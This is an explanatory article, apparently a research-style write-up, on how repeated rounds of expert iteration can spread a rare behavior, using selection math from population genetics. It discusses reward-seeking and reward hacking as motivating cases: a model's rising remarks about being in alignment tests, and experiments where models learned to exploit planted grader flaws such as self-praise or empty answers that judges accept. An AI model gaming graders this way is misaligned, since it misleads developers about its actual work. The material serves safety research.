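# How repeated rounds of expert iteration can spread a rare behavior

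## Expert iteration and the question of rare behaviors

Expert iteration trains a machine-learning model on its own successful work. In each round, the model makes many attempts at a set of problems, a filter keeps the successful attempts, and training adjusts the model to produce more like them. Developers use the method mostly on language models, which write text by repeatedly drawing the next word or word fragment from a probability distribution. They use it mostly for work that a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming.

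Because sampling is random, a model does not approach a problem the same way every time. Suppose that one attempt in a thousand shows some behavior, such as testing an answer on a small example before giving it, and that attempts with this behavior pass the filter more often than attempts without it. Someone who reads fifty outputs will probably not see it. But the filter favors the behavior in every round, so to a first approximation its frequency grows exponentially, at a rate that depends on how strongly the filter favors it. The behavior can also disappear in the first round by chance, or be displaced by another that passes even more often.

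Researchers in AI alignment, who study whether AI systems do what their developers intend, ask this question about reward-seeking, which is reasoning about how the grader will score an attempt and choosing actions for the sake of the score. It differs from reward hacking, which is scoring well by exploiting a flaw in the filter or reward instead of doing the task as intended. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out that a model can hack out of narrow habit, for instance by always skipping difficult tests, without reasoning about the grader, and that a reward-seeking model can behave perfectly well. Reward-seeking may be rare before training. *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that if training has never reinforced thoughts about reward, they need not drive a model's decisions. The worry is that a few such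 thoughts do occur, help the score, and gain influence because the behavior they cause gets selected, as *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes. Some evidence of growth comes from *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, in which Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) followed OpenAI's o3 model through part of its training. Explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of samples on such tests, although the training included no such tests. That training used reinforcement learning, a broader family of methods that adjust a model by the scores of its attempts, so the result does not show whether the simpler loop of expert iteration would do the same.

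### The loop

The inputs are an original model M₀, a set of problems, a filter, a number of attempts per problem n, and a number of rounds T. For each round t from 1 to T:

1. Draw n attempts at every problem from the latest model, Mₜ₋₁.
2. Run the filter on the attempts and keep the ones it accepts, up to a cap for each problem if there is one.
3. Fine-tune a model on the kept attempts, that is, train an existing model further on this small, chosen set of examples. The starting point is either M₀ or Mₜ₋₁. Call the result Mₜ.

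The output is the last model, M_T. The kept attempts are also useful, since a developer can train a different model on them.

### From tree search to filters

The name "expert iteration" comes from *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, in which Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) trained a program to play Hex, a board game where two players race to connect opposite edges of the board. The expert was a tree search that ran 10,000 simulated games before each move and chose the move it had explored most. The apprentice was a neural network that learned to imitate the search but chose moves immediately, without looking ahead. The network then guided the next search toward promising moves, which made the expert stronger and gave the network better moves to imitate. A search guided by a trained network won 97% of its games against an unguided one, whereas doubling the number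 of simulations gave a win rate of only 56%.

The language-model versions dropped the search. In *STaR*, Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) prompted a model to reason its way to an answer, kept the reasoning whenever the answer was right, and retrained the model on it. The answer check replaced the expert, but it is weaker than tree search because it can only select among attempts the model has already made, while tree search could find strong moves far from anything the network would have played. Zelikman and colleagues ran into this limit, because problems the model failed added nothing to the training data, and the loop stopped improving once the model solved no new ones. To address this, they gave the model the right answer as a hint, had it write reasoning that led to that answer, and deleted the hint from the training copy. With hints, accuracy at adding two-digit numbers rose from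 under 1% to 32% in one round. Without them, the model generally had to get good at sums of one length before it improved at the next.

Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, replaced the answer check with a reward model, a second network that predicts which responses people prefer, and kept the best-scoring of several attempts. Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, returned to checking answers and ran the loop on Google's PaLM 2 language models, calling the method ReST-EM. They also tested whether several rounds work better than one large batch. On competition mathematics, a single round with three times as many solutions per problem gave 40.3% accuracy, slightly below the 41% reached after two ordinary rounds and the 41.9% after three. Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, reported a stronger advantage for repeated rounds,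 finding that drawing from the current model was far more sample-efficient than continuing to draw from the starting one.

These methods are no longer current, but the loop is still in use. Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) used it in *AUXSPEC* to train the language model Qwen3.8-27B to write formal specifications, which state exactly what a program should do, in the proof language Lean. Their filter accepted an output only if the file compiled, the tests passed and other language models acting as judges approved. In the first round it accepted 2,268 of 5,239 attempts, each of which could include several repairs. Adding that round's data raised the fraction of test problems for which the model wrote an acceptable specification within four tries from 30.7% to 39.3%. The figure reached 47.3% after two more rounds, though more than a thousand new problems were added to the training data at the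 same stage and must account for some of the gain. The first two rounds both sampled from a model trained only on the starting data, and only the last sampled from a model trained on earlier rounds' output, so a behavior that the filter favored had two successive chances to become more common, rather than three.

### Choices within the loop

The methods differ in a few settings that turn out to matter for a rare behavior.

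| Method | Attempts per problem | Filter | Most kept per problem | Each round trains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STaR, by Zelikman and colleagues | 1, plus 1 with a hint after a failure | Right final answer | 1 | The original model |
| RAFT, by Dong and colleagues | K, a setting | Highest score of the K | 1 | The current model |
| ReST-EM, by Singh and colleagues | 32 in mathematics, 64 in code | Right answer, or all tests passed | 10 | The original model |
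| AuxSpec, by Wang and colleagues | 1 per task, with repairs | Compiler, tests and judges | 3 per task | The original model |

An uncommon approach is more likely to appear when a model makes more attempts or samples at a higher temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often. But Zelikman and colleagues found that higher temperatures produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and that training on these made the model worse. Singh and colleagues sampled at 0.7, one of the temperatures that had failed for STaR, and still got clear gains with their larger models.

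A pass/fail filter checks each attempt separately, so it may keep every attempt at an easy problem and none at a hard one. A best-of-N filter, such as RAFT's, ranks the N attempts at a problem and keeps the top one, so each problem contributes exactly one example even if all the attempts were poor.

The cap keeps easy problems from supplying most of the training data under a pass/fail filter, and Singh and colleagues set theirs at 10 for this reason. The cap in AuxSpec had little effect, removing 11 samples from a collection that ended up with more than 19,000.

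The remaining choice is which model each round of training starts from. Refitting from the base starts each round from the original model, so only the selected data passes between rounds. Continued training starts from the previous round's model, so the weights (the numbers inside the network that training adjusts) also pass between rounds. Zelikman and colleagues refitted to avoid overfitting, which is learning the training problems too specifically. Singh and colleagues compared the two approaches on code. Scores were similar on the kind of problem the model had trained on, but refitting did substantially better on HumanEval, a separate programming test. *Backpropagating Verifier Rewards Through Continuous Flow Language Models* (2026) describes a method that still uses continued training.

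In each round, Wang and colleagues trained on the samples from all rounds so far, as Anthony and colleagues did in one version of their Hex program. ReST-EM used only the latest round's samples. Pooling samples across rounds should slow the spread of a rare behavior, because few of the early samples contain it.

### Share, acceptance rate and pass@k

The share of a behavior is the fraction of a model's attempts that show it, counting both the attempts the filter keeps and those it discards. The share depends on the problems. For example, a habit of testing small examples may have a share of 5% on programming tasks and zero on history questions.

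The acceptance rate is the probability that an attempt of a given kind passes the filter. Attempts with a behavior and attempts without it have separate acceptance rates, and the filter favors the behavior if the first rate is higher. A filter responds only to what it checks, so worthless reasoning can have a fairly high acceptance rate. Zelikman and colleagues trained on multiple-choice questions with five options, where a blind guess passes about 20% of the time and a crude rule of thumb, such as choosing the option closest in meaning to the question, passes about 30%. A behavior can also have a high acceptance rate without causing success, if it tends to occur in attempts that succeed for other reasons. Under a best-of-N filter, the rate also depends on the other attempts in the group. It averages 1/N over all attempts, but an attempt that reliably outscores the others passes nearly every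 time it appears.

The measure pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds, averaged over problems. Take a single problem that the model solves with probability p on each independent attempt. All k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If the model solves the problem one time in a thousand, pass@1 is 0.1%, pass@64 is about 6% and pass@1000 is about 63%.

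Pass@1 is an average over problems, so it doesn't show whether a model's successes are concentrated on some problems or spread across all of them. A model that always solves the same half of the problems and always fails the rest has a pass@1 of 50%, and its pass@k stays at 50% for every k. A model that solves every problem half the time has the same pass@1, but its pass@4 is 94%. The rise from pass@1 to pass@k reflects how much a model's attempts at the same problem vary in success. Singh and colleagues reported pass@k for ReST-EM to check the diversity of its outputs.

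Measuring pass@k takes some care, because p is unknown. Putting the observed success rate into the formula gives too low an answer on average, as *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), the source of the standard definition, explains. Its estimator starts from n samples, of which c succeed, and computes the chance that k of them, picked without replacement, include at least one success:

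1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. With exactly k samples per problem, as in the four tries of AuxSpec, this reduces to counting the problems with at least one success.

### Equal weight for every kept sample

Finally, ordinary fine-tuning gives equal weight to every sample that passes the filter. It minimizes the average of −log p(y | x) over the training set, where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to response y on problem x. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes the effect as a coefficient on each response's contribution to the update, equal to 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one. The coefficient doesn't depend on how improbable the response was when the model produced it. If 10 of 5,000 kept samples show a behavior, they make up 10 of the 5,000 terms in the average,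 whether they were flukes or routine.

The same result follows from reinforcement learning. *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025) compares the update rules of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning averages the gradient of log p(y | x), the direction of change that makes a response more likely, over a fixed set of examples. The policy gradient, the basic rule of reinforcement learning, averages the same quantity over the model's own attempts, after multiplying each by its reward. If the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, this removes the failures from the update, as a pass/fail filter does. Zelikman and colleagues therefore describe STaR as an approximation to the policy gradient. The match is inexact partly because the loop takes many training steps on one batch of attempts before it draws new ones.

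Equal weighting does not by itself make a rare behavior common, but it means that rarity reduces the behavior's influence only at the sampling step, and not again in fine-tuning. Suppose a behavior appears once in a thousand attempts. If training also weighted each sample by how common its behavior was, this behavior would enter the average with a weight of about one in a million, and no ordinary filter could make up the loss.

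Improbable samples even get a somewhat stronger push than probable ones. To choose its next word, a model gives each candidate a raw score and then converts the scores to probabilities. The gradient of log p with respect to the chosen word's raw score is 1 − p, so a word with probability 0.9 gets a push of 0.1, and a word with probability 0.001 gets a push of 0.999. Zelikman and colleagues noticed this effect in STaR, where the answers the model was most confident about gave the weakest training signal.

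The average loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the training set. A model that fits its kept samples perfectly would therefore show the behavior in the next round at the same rate as it appears in those samples.

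## How filtering multiplies a behavior's share each round

The effect of one round on a rare behavior is easiest to calculate in an idealized loop. In this loop, the model makes unlimited attempts, so luck plays no part, and the acceptance rates stay fixed from round to round. After retraining, the behavior's share in the new model equals its share among the kept attempts. Real training breaks all of these assumptions to some degree, but the idealized loop is enough to show what determines how fast a behavior spreads.

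### The odds recursion

Let p be the share of the behavior, a the acceptance rate of attempts that show it, and b the acceptance rate of attempts that don't. A fraction p·a of all attempts show the behavior and pass, and a fraction (1 − p)·b pass without it. The behavior's share among the kept attempts, and so in the next model, is

p′ = p·a / (p·a + (1 − p)·b).

The formula is simpler in terms of the odds, p/(1 − p), which give the number of attempts with the behavior for each attempt without it. The new share of attempts without the behavior is 1 − p′ = (1 − p)·b / (p·a + (1 − p)·b). Dividing p′ by this cancels the denominators and leaves

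p′/(1 − p′) = (a/b) · p/(1 − p).

Each round therefore multiplies the odds by the selection ratio w = a/b, and t rounds multiply them by w^t. Only this ratio affects how fast the behavior spreads, so a strict filter that passes 5% of attempts with the behavior and 1% of the others spreads it exactly as fast as a lenient filter that passes 50% and 10%. Drossel makes the same point about natural selection in *Biological Evolution and Statistical Physics*. Biologists define an organism's fitness as its expected number of surviving offspring, and in a population of fixed size only the ratios between fitness values matter.

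Suppose a behavior appears in one attempt in a thousand, and the filter accepts 50% of attempts that show it and 10% of those that don't, so w = 5. Out of a million attempts, 1,000 show the behavior and 500 of these pass. Of the other 999,000, 99,900 pass. The behavior now makes up 500 of the 100,400 kept attempts, or about 0.5%. Repeating the calculation gives the following.

| Rounds completed | Share of the behavior | Attempts that pass the filter |
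|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10.0% |
| 1 | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 11.0% |
| 3 | 11.1% | 14.4% |
| 4 | 38.5% | 25.4% |
| 5 | 75.8% | 40.3% |
| 6 | 94.0% | 47.6% |

While the behavior is rare, its share grows almost fivefold per round, matching the exponential growth in the first approximation. Growth slows later because few attempts without the behavior are left to displace. Over the first two rounds, the behavior becomes 24 times as common while the pass rate rises by one percentage point, so a developer who tracked only the pass rate would have little reason to look for a change in how the model works.

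For a behavior to grow from a share of 0.1% to one half, its odds must rise from 1/999 to 1, which takes ln(999)/ln(w) rounds. That is about 73 rounds for w = 1.1, 10 for w = 2, and 3 for w = 10. The starting share matters much less than the ratio w. With w = 2, a behavior that starts at one in a million needs 20 rounds to reach half, twice as many as one that starts at one in a thousand. But developers often stop after about three rounds. In that time, a ratio of 1.1 would raise a share of 0.1% to 0.13%, and a ratio of 2 would raise it to 0.8%.

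The ratio w is at most 1/b, because an acceptance rate cannot exceed 1. Its maximum is 2 if ordinary attempts pass half the time, and 100 if they pass one time in a hundred. Selection can therefore be much stronger on hard problems than on easy ones. If b = 0, only attempts that show the behavior pass the filter, so one round takes it from any nonzero starting share to 100%. Compounding over rounds matters only when other attempts also pass.

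In each round, the behavior's share is multiplied by a divided by the overall acceptance rate. Because a cannot exceed 1, the share can grow by at most a factor of 1 divided by the overall rate. Wang and colleagues' filter accepted 43% of attempts in the first round of AuxSpec, so no behavior could have been more than 2.3 times as common among the kept attempts as among all attempts.

Population geneticists use the same recursion to track a gene variant. *Disentangling Signatures of Selection Before and After European Colonization in Latin Americans* writes it as p′ = (1 + s)p / (1 + s·p), where s is the selection coefficient, so 1 + s corresponds to w. If s changes between generations, the 1 + s factors multiply, and their order makes no difference. Likewise, if the filter changes between rounds, a round with w = 5 followed by one with w = 0.2 returns the behavior to its original share.

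The recursion also lets us estimate the selection ratio, w, from the share at two points, without knowing the acceptance rates. The change in the logarithm of the odds, divided by the number of rounds, gives ln(w). *Revisiting the Evolution of Lactase Persistence* applies this kind of estimate to a gene variant that lets adults digest milk. Among the Toda of southern India, the variant rose from an assumed 7.8% to 61% in about 125 generations, so its odds grew by about 2.4% per generation. A filter with w = 5 would raise the odds in two rounds by at least as much as those 125 generations did.

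### Filters that keep the best of N

Under a best-of-N filter, suppose that attempts with the behavior always rank above attempts without it. One of them then wins whenever the group of N contains at least one, and so

p′ = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

This is the formula for pass@k, with the behavior in place of success. It can also be written as 1 − p′ = (1 − p)^N, so each round raises the share of samples without the behavior to the power N. After t rounds that share is (1 − p₀)^(N^t), where p₀ is the behavior's starting share. A single round of best-of-N^t would give the same result.

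With N = 10 attempts per problem, a behavior that starts at 0.1% rises to 1.0%, 9.5%, 63% and 99.995% over four rounds. Reaching that final share in one round would take 10,000 attempts per problem, compared with 40 across the four rounds.

The equivalence holds for whole distributions of responses, not just for a single behavior. In *BOND*, Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) used it to avoid needing a large N. They first trained a summarization model to imitate the best of 4, 8 or 16 samples from a fixed starting model. The average reward leveled off in each case, soonest for the smallest N. They then used groups of only 2 or 4 but updated the model that supplied the samples every 1,000 training steps, and the reward kept rising. The two methods reached about the same reward at a given distance from the original model, but the repeated rounds moved the model further from it. Google DeepMind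 used a version with groups of two to train its Gemma 1.1 models. By the formula, ten ideal rounds of best-of-2 equal best-of-1,024, enough to bring a top-ranked behavior from 0.1% to 64%.

Some current systems use much larger groups. *Explicitly capturing demonstrator multi-modality for distillation into diffusion policies* (2026) describes expert iteration for a network that chooses actions in a simulated environment. At each decision, the search draws 100 actions, simulates the first 20 time steps of each, discards those that fail, and executes the best of the rest. If one in a thousand proposed actions showed a behavior that always ranked first, its share under the formula would rise to 9.5% after one round and 99.995% after two. The behavior would spread more slowly in the actual loop, which also trains on data from earlier rounds, with a weight that falls by a fifth each round.

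Under best-of-N, the multiplier on the odds rises as the behavior spreads. In the example with N = 10, it is about 10, 10.5, 16 and 12,900 in successive rounds. An attempt without the behavior can be selected only if the other nine also lack it, which is nearly always true at first but almost never true once the behavior is common. The last attempts without the behavior therefore disappear much faster than under a pass/fail filter. The behavior's share can grow at most N-fold in a round, because the filter keeps one attempt in N.

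Few behaviors always rank first. Sessa and colleagues derived the exact probability that best-of-N selects any given response. When each individual response is improbable, as long texts usually are, selection multiplies a response's probability by approximately N·q^(N−1), where q is the fraction of responses that it outranks. With N = 10, a response that outranks 90% of the others becomes 3.9 times as likely, and a response of median quality becomes about 50 times less likely. Only responses above about the 77th percentile become more likely. A behavior can therefore be clearly better than average and still become less common if it seldom produces the best of ten responses.

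### The replicator equation

A model usually has many ways of approaching a problem. The discrete replicator equation, a standard description of natural selection, covers any number of competing types. In the form given by Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, it is

xᵢ′ = xᵢ · fᵢ(x) / f̄(x),

where xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ(x) is its fitness, which may depend on the whole mix of types x, and f̄(x) is the average fitness, the sum of xᵢ·fᵢ(x) over all types. If the types are "attempts with the behavior" and "attempts without it", and the fitness values are their acceptance rates a and b, the average is p·a + (1 − p)·b and the equation becomes the recursion above.

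A behavior's share of attempts grows when its acceptance rate is above the average. As successful behaviors spread, the average rises, so a behavior that was growing can start to shrink even though its own acceptance rate hasn't changed. Suppose that 98.9% of attempts use an ordinary approach that passes 10% of the time, 1% use a better one that passes 30% of the time, and 0.1% use the best one, which passes 50% of the time. After five rounds, the middle approach has risen to 37% of attempts and the best to 48%. After ten rounds, the middle approach has fallen to 6%. For most of the first five rounds, the middle approach is more common than the best one, so someone watching only those rounds would have spent most of them expecting the wrong approach to win.

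Under best-of-N, the same reversal can come sooner. With N = 10, a response that beats 90% of the original responses becomes about four times as common in the first round. Two such rounds are equivalent to one round with N = 100, so after the second round the response's share is 100 × 0.9^99, or about 0.003, times its original share.

The recursion also matches Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. As Harper points out, shares correspond to prior probabilities, fitness to the likelihood of the evidence, and the new shares to the revised probabilities. In expert iteration, the evidence is that an attempt passed the filter, and the new share is the probability that an attempt shows the behavior given that it passed. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009) identifies Bayesian updating with the special case in which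 fitness does not depend on how common each type is, so the match is closest for a pass/fail filter with fixed acceptance rates. A best-of-N filter falls outside that case because an attempt's chance of winning depends on the attempts it competes against.

Ordinary policy-gradient training follows a different equation. *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) derives it for a model that chooses among whole behaviors by raw scores, as a language model chooses among words, when training adjusts the scores in small steps. Each score changes at the rate xᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), which is the behavior's share multiplied by its advantage over the average. With two behaviors, the logarithm of the odds then grows at a rate proportional to p(1 − p), so it grows about 250 times more slowly at a share of 0.1% than at 50%. In the odds recursion, the logarithm grows by ln(w)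 per round at every share.

In *Neural Replicator Dynamics* (2019), Hennes, Morrill and colleagues used a simple game to show how the extra factor can slow adaptation. Two players each choose heads or tails, and the learner scores when the choices match. The opponent played heads for the first 40% of the rounds and tails afterward. By the switch, a policy-gradient learner had made tails so improbable that it was slow to start playing tails again. A learner that followed the replicator equation adapted faster.

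Expert iteration avoids this slowdown if each round of training continues until the model matches the frequencies in the kept data. If a developer stopped after a few small steps, a rare behavior's share would grow much less than the recursion predicts, even if the filter strongly favored that behavior.

### Selection by graded reward

Many filters are partly random and only make preferred outputs more likely to be kept. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues analyzed a training loop with this kind of filter in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (2024). Their example was an image generator that shows users several pictures and later trains on the ones they pick. They assumed that a user sees K candidates drawn from the current model and picks candidate x with probability proportional to e^r(x), where the reward r(x) measures how much people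 like the picture. The next model learns the distribution of the picks.

The probability of x changes in each round by the factor

H(x) = E[ K·e^r(x) / (e^r(x) + the sum of e^r over the other K − 1 candidates) ],

where E denotes the average over random draws of the other candidates. As K grows, the sum in the denominator settles toward K times its average, and the update approaches

p_{t+1}(x) = p_t(x) · e^r(x) / E[e^r],

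with the average now taken over the current model's outputs. This is the replicator equation with fitness e^r, so the reward acts as the logarithm of fitness. The same form appears in biology. *Fitness Inference from Short-Read Data* models competing strains of influenza by multiplying each strain's frequency by an exponential and rescaling. In these terms, a selection ratio of 5 corresponds to a reward advantage of ln(5), about 1.6.

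When the number of candidates K is finite, H(x) is always below K, so no output can become more than K times as likely in one round, however high its reward. A finite K also slows growth when the factor is well below K. For a rare behavior with e^r = 5 among ordinary outputs with e^r = 1, the factor is 5K/(K + 4), which is 2.5 when users choose among four candidates and 4.8 when they choose among a hundred. Showing fewer candidates therefore weakens selection, and Ferbach and colleagues describe a small K as a form of regularization, meaning that it limits how far training can move the model.

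In the limit of many candidates, the updates multiply, and after t rounds the model's distribution is proportional to p₀(x)·e^(t·r(x)). Reinforcement learning from human feedback maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, which measures how far the new distribution is from the original. The best distribution is then proportional to p₀(x)·e^(r(x)/β). The two expressions agree when β = 1/t, so each additional round is equivalent to a weaker penalty. Ten rounds of picking favorites and retraining have the same effect as maximizing reward with a penalty coefficient of 0.1, although nobody computes a reward or a penalty.

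Sessa and colleagues found a similar equivalence for best-of-N, which maximizes a reward based on the logarithm of a response's rank, with a coefficient of 1/(N − 1). Since t rounds of best-of-N are equivalent to one round of best-of-N^t, the coefficient after t rounds is 1/(N^t − 1). It is 1/999 after three rounds of best-of-10, compared with 1/3 after three rounds of the loop with random picks. The two coefficients apply to different rewards, so their sizes aren't directly comparable, but the best-of-N coefficient shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, while the coefficient for random picks shrinks only in proportion to 1/t.

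Ferbach and colleagues also proved that if the loop runs forever on picked outputs alone, the model converges to its original distribution restricted to the outputs with the highest reward, provided that the original model gave those outputs some probability. Outputs with even slightly lower reward disappear. Outputs tied for the highest reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, because selection favors them equally. An output that starts with zero probability stays at zero, because each round only multiplies existing probabilities.

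The theory held up in experiments on small images. Ferbach and colleagues started with a generator trained on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures in ten equally common classes. In each round they generated 50,000 images and kept 2,500. When the reward was the probability, according to a separate classifier, that an image showed an airplane, airplanes took over within ten rounds. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it judged most likely. This reward didn't target any particular class, but the classes still became more and more unequal because the classifier was more confident about some than others. The second result is more relevant to language models, where filters seldom target the rare behaviors they spread. Both results are still modest evidence about rare behaviors, because a class that starts at about 10% needs much less growth than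 a behavior that starts at 0.1%.

### Reward gain and Fisher's theorem

The speed of improvement depends on how much the current outputs differ in quality. Ferbach and colleagues expressed this as a bound on the gain in one round:

E_{t+1}[e^r] ≥ E_t[e^r] + ((K − 1)/K) · Var_t[e^r] / e^(r*).

Here E_t and Var_t are the average and variance over the model's outputs in round t, and r* is the highest reward the original model could reach. If all outputs had the same reward, the variance would be zero and the average reward would not improve.

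Biology has an older result of the same kind. In 1930 the statistician Ronald Fisher stated his "fundamental theorem of natural selection", according to which the rate of increase in fitness equals the genetic variance in fitness. A version for separate generations follows from the replicator equation in two lines. With fixed fitness values, the new average is the sum of xᵢ·(fᵢ/f̄)·fᵢ, which is the average of f² divided by f̄. Subtracting the old average gives

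change in average fitness = Var[f] / f̄.

*Multiscale Structure in Eco-Evolutionary Dynamics* (2015) presents the same identity in terms of relative fitness, which is fitness divided by the average, so the change equals the variance. The bound of Ferbach and colleagues is a looser version of this equation. In the limit of many candidates, the exact gain is Var[e^r]/E[e^r]. The bound replaces the average in the denominator with the maximum, e^(r*), which can only make the fraction smaller. Their proof adds a guarantee for small K, where fitness depends on the other candidates and the simple identity doesn't apply.

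The identity explains the lag in the table above. For two kinds of attempts, the variance in acceptance rate is p(1 − p)(a − b)². At a share of 0.1%, the variance is tiny, and the first round adds 0.16 percentage points to the pass rate. The fifth round starts from a share of 38.5% and adds 14.9 points. After six rounds the behavior is nearly universal, and the next round adds only 1.9 points. *Population Genetics and Evolution* (2018), a set of lecture notes, describes the same pattern in organisms, where selection ends when the fittest type takes over and the variance falls to zero. In this model, a flat pass rate can therefore mean either that nothing useful is spreading or that something useful is still too rare to affect the average.

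Fisher's theorem does not guarantee that average fitness will rise, though many biologists read it that way, which is partly why they argued about it for decades. *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection* explains that when fitness depends on the mix of types, the change in average fitness has two parts. One comes from selection and equals the variance in fitness, and the other comes from changes in the fitness values themselves. In best-of-N, for example, the filter keeps one attempt in N every round, so the average acceptance rate stays at 1/N even while a superior behavior takes over. The gain from selection exactly offsets the loss from each attempt facing stronger competition.

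The guarantee of a rising average also covers only the quantity used for selection. Wei and Zhang (2025), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, extended the bound to a loop in which some users pick according to a different reward, for example because a competitor has paid them to mislead the model. This adds a term to the bound for the covariance between the two rewards. If outputs that score well on one tend to score well on the other, the average of the true reward still rises. If the covariance is negative, the guarantee fails, and the true reward may fall or oscillate. The same reasoning applies to a flawed filter that rewards something other than good work. Selection raises the filter's score, but it raises the quality the developer wanted only if the two are positively correlated among the model's current attempts.

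### The assumptions behind the numbers

Faithful copying needs a careful definition because a perfect copy would stop the growth. *RL's Razor* (2025) shows that keeping only the attempts that pass produces the original distribution conditioned on passing. Of all distributions whose outputs always pass, this one has the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Suppose a model learned this distribution exactly, and the next round used the same problems and a filter that always gave the same result for the same attempt. Every attempt would then pass, so the filter would remove nothing, and the behavior in the example would stay at 0.5% in every later round.

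The recursion applies when training preserves the behavior but doesn't change how often it succeeds. For example, a model might learn from its kept attempts to test answers on small examples, but testing might still lead to success only half the time on new problems. Attempts with and without testing still fail sometimes, so the filter can favor one kind over the other again. Real training lies between these extremes. It usually also teaches the model to solve more problems without the behavior, which raises b and lowers the selection ratio.

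The preferences behind a filter can change too. Ferbach and colleagues assumed that r stays constant, but *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets users' tastes shift in response to what the model shows them, which changes where the loop settles. Replacing the reward model or adding harder problems between rounds has a similar effect, and the growth then depends on the product of the ratios in the individual rounds.

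*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (2026) notes that the match between the replicator equation and Bayes' rule holds only for selection without mutation in an infinite population. In training, the counterpart of mutation is copying error. The new model may show the behavior less often than its training data did, especially if the developer mixes in original data or penalizes distance from the original model. If each round of retraining also multiplied the odds by a factor c, the behavior would grow only when c·w was greater than 1. With w = 1.5 and c = 0.6, the odds of the behavior would fall by a tenth per round even though the filter favored it.

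The assumption of unlimited attempts matters most in the first round, when the behavior is rarest. A behavior with a 0.1% share appears about a thousand times in a million attempts, but only 0.5 times on average in 500. If it doesn't appear at all, filtering can't increase its share, whatever the selection ratio.

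## Whether a rare behavior is sampled and kept at all

Each round samples a finite number of attempts, so a rare behavior may not appear at all, or it may pass the filter in one round and be missing from the next. Population geneticists call such random changes drift. Drift matters most while only a few attempts show the behavior.

### The chance of turning up

A behavior with share p appears at least once in n attempts with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, the same formula as pass@k. At a share of 0.1%, the probability that it appears for a given problem is 0.8% with 8 attempts, 3% with the 32 attempts that Singh and colleagues made at each mathematics problem, and 63% with 1,000.

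But a round covers many problems, and the behavior needs to pass the filter on only one of them. The expected number of kept attempts that show the behavior, λ, is the total number of attempts times p times the acceptance rate a. When there are many attempts and each has a small chance, the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, and the probability of keeping none is e^(−λ). Suppose p is 0.1% and the filter accepts half of the attempts with the behavior. With 2,000 problems and 8 attempts at each, 16 of the 16,000 attempts show the behavior on average and 8 pass, so the chance of keeping none is 0.03%. With only 100 problems, λ is 0.4 and the chance of keeping none is 67%.

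An average success rate can be misleading about individual problems. *From Noise to Diversity* (2026) reports a test in which a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model made eight attempts at each of a set of hard problems, and 5.54% of the attempts were correct. If every problem had had that success rate, the model would have solved 37% of them at least once. It solved only 23.75% because the successes were concentrated on some problems. In *Is it RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) drew 192 attempts at each of 100 counting problems and still got no correct answer on five of them. A rare behavior may also be concentrated on certain problems, in which case including the right kind of problem in the training set matters more than the number of attempts at each one.

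More attempts still help a rare behavior spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) found that reward hacking became dominant earlier in coding experiments with reinforcement learning when the model made more attempts per prompt.

### Rewarded behaviors that did not take hold

Developers seldom know everything their filter rewards, so they would not notice a rewarded behavior that failed to spread. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by planting known flaws in the reward. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses two language models as judges. One scores each answer against a rubric, a written list of criteria. The other checks for one planted feature and adds a bonus of 0.5 if it finds it. The four planted features were particular words, blessing phrases, self-praise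 and a fixed layout.

They trained the language model Qwen3-4B on two sets of prompts: VerInstruct, which tests instruction following, and HealthBench, which contains health questions. Each run rewarded one feature on one set, for a total of eight settings. They used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of attempts at each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

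In six settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting anywhere from step 68 to step 478. It did not learn to do so for blessing phrases on VerInstruct or for the fixed layout on HealthBench. Both features spread on the other set of prompts, blessing phrases from step 68 and the fixed layout from step 301, so the model could produce them. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that the features were too uncommon in those domains for the model to discover within the standard training time, and they expect that much longer training would have been needed. Answers to instruction-following tasks seldom end with a polite closing, and answers to complex medical questions seldom have a rigid layout.

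This explanation is plausible, but they did not measure how often the untrained model produced either feature. Their other results suggest an alternative. Self-praise, which was less common in good answers than in poor ones early in training, took longest to spread on both sets. A rigid layout may likewise have lowered a medical answer's rubric score by more than the bonus added. In that case, the feature failed to spread because its selection ratio was too low, and longer training would not have helped.

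Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, did measure the starting rates. They used GRPO to train a small general-purpose language model on mathematics problems, with rewards from language-model judges that sometimes accept empty answers, such as a bare claim to be correct. A model without special preparation gave only 5 such answers in 76,800 attempts and never began to exploit the judge. For most runs, they therefore fine-tuned the model before GRPO on data that contained 14 kinds of empty answer, each making up 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples. Before GRPO began, they multiplied the rate at which the model gave each kind by the rate at which the judge accepted it (p times a in the notation used here).

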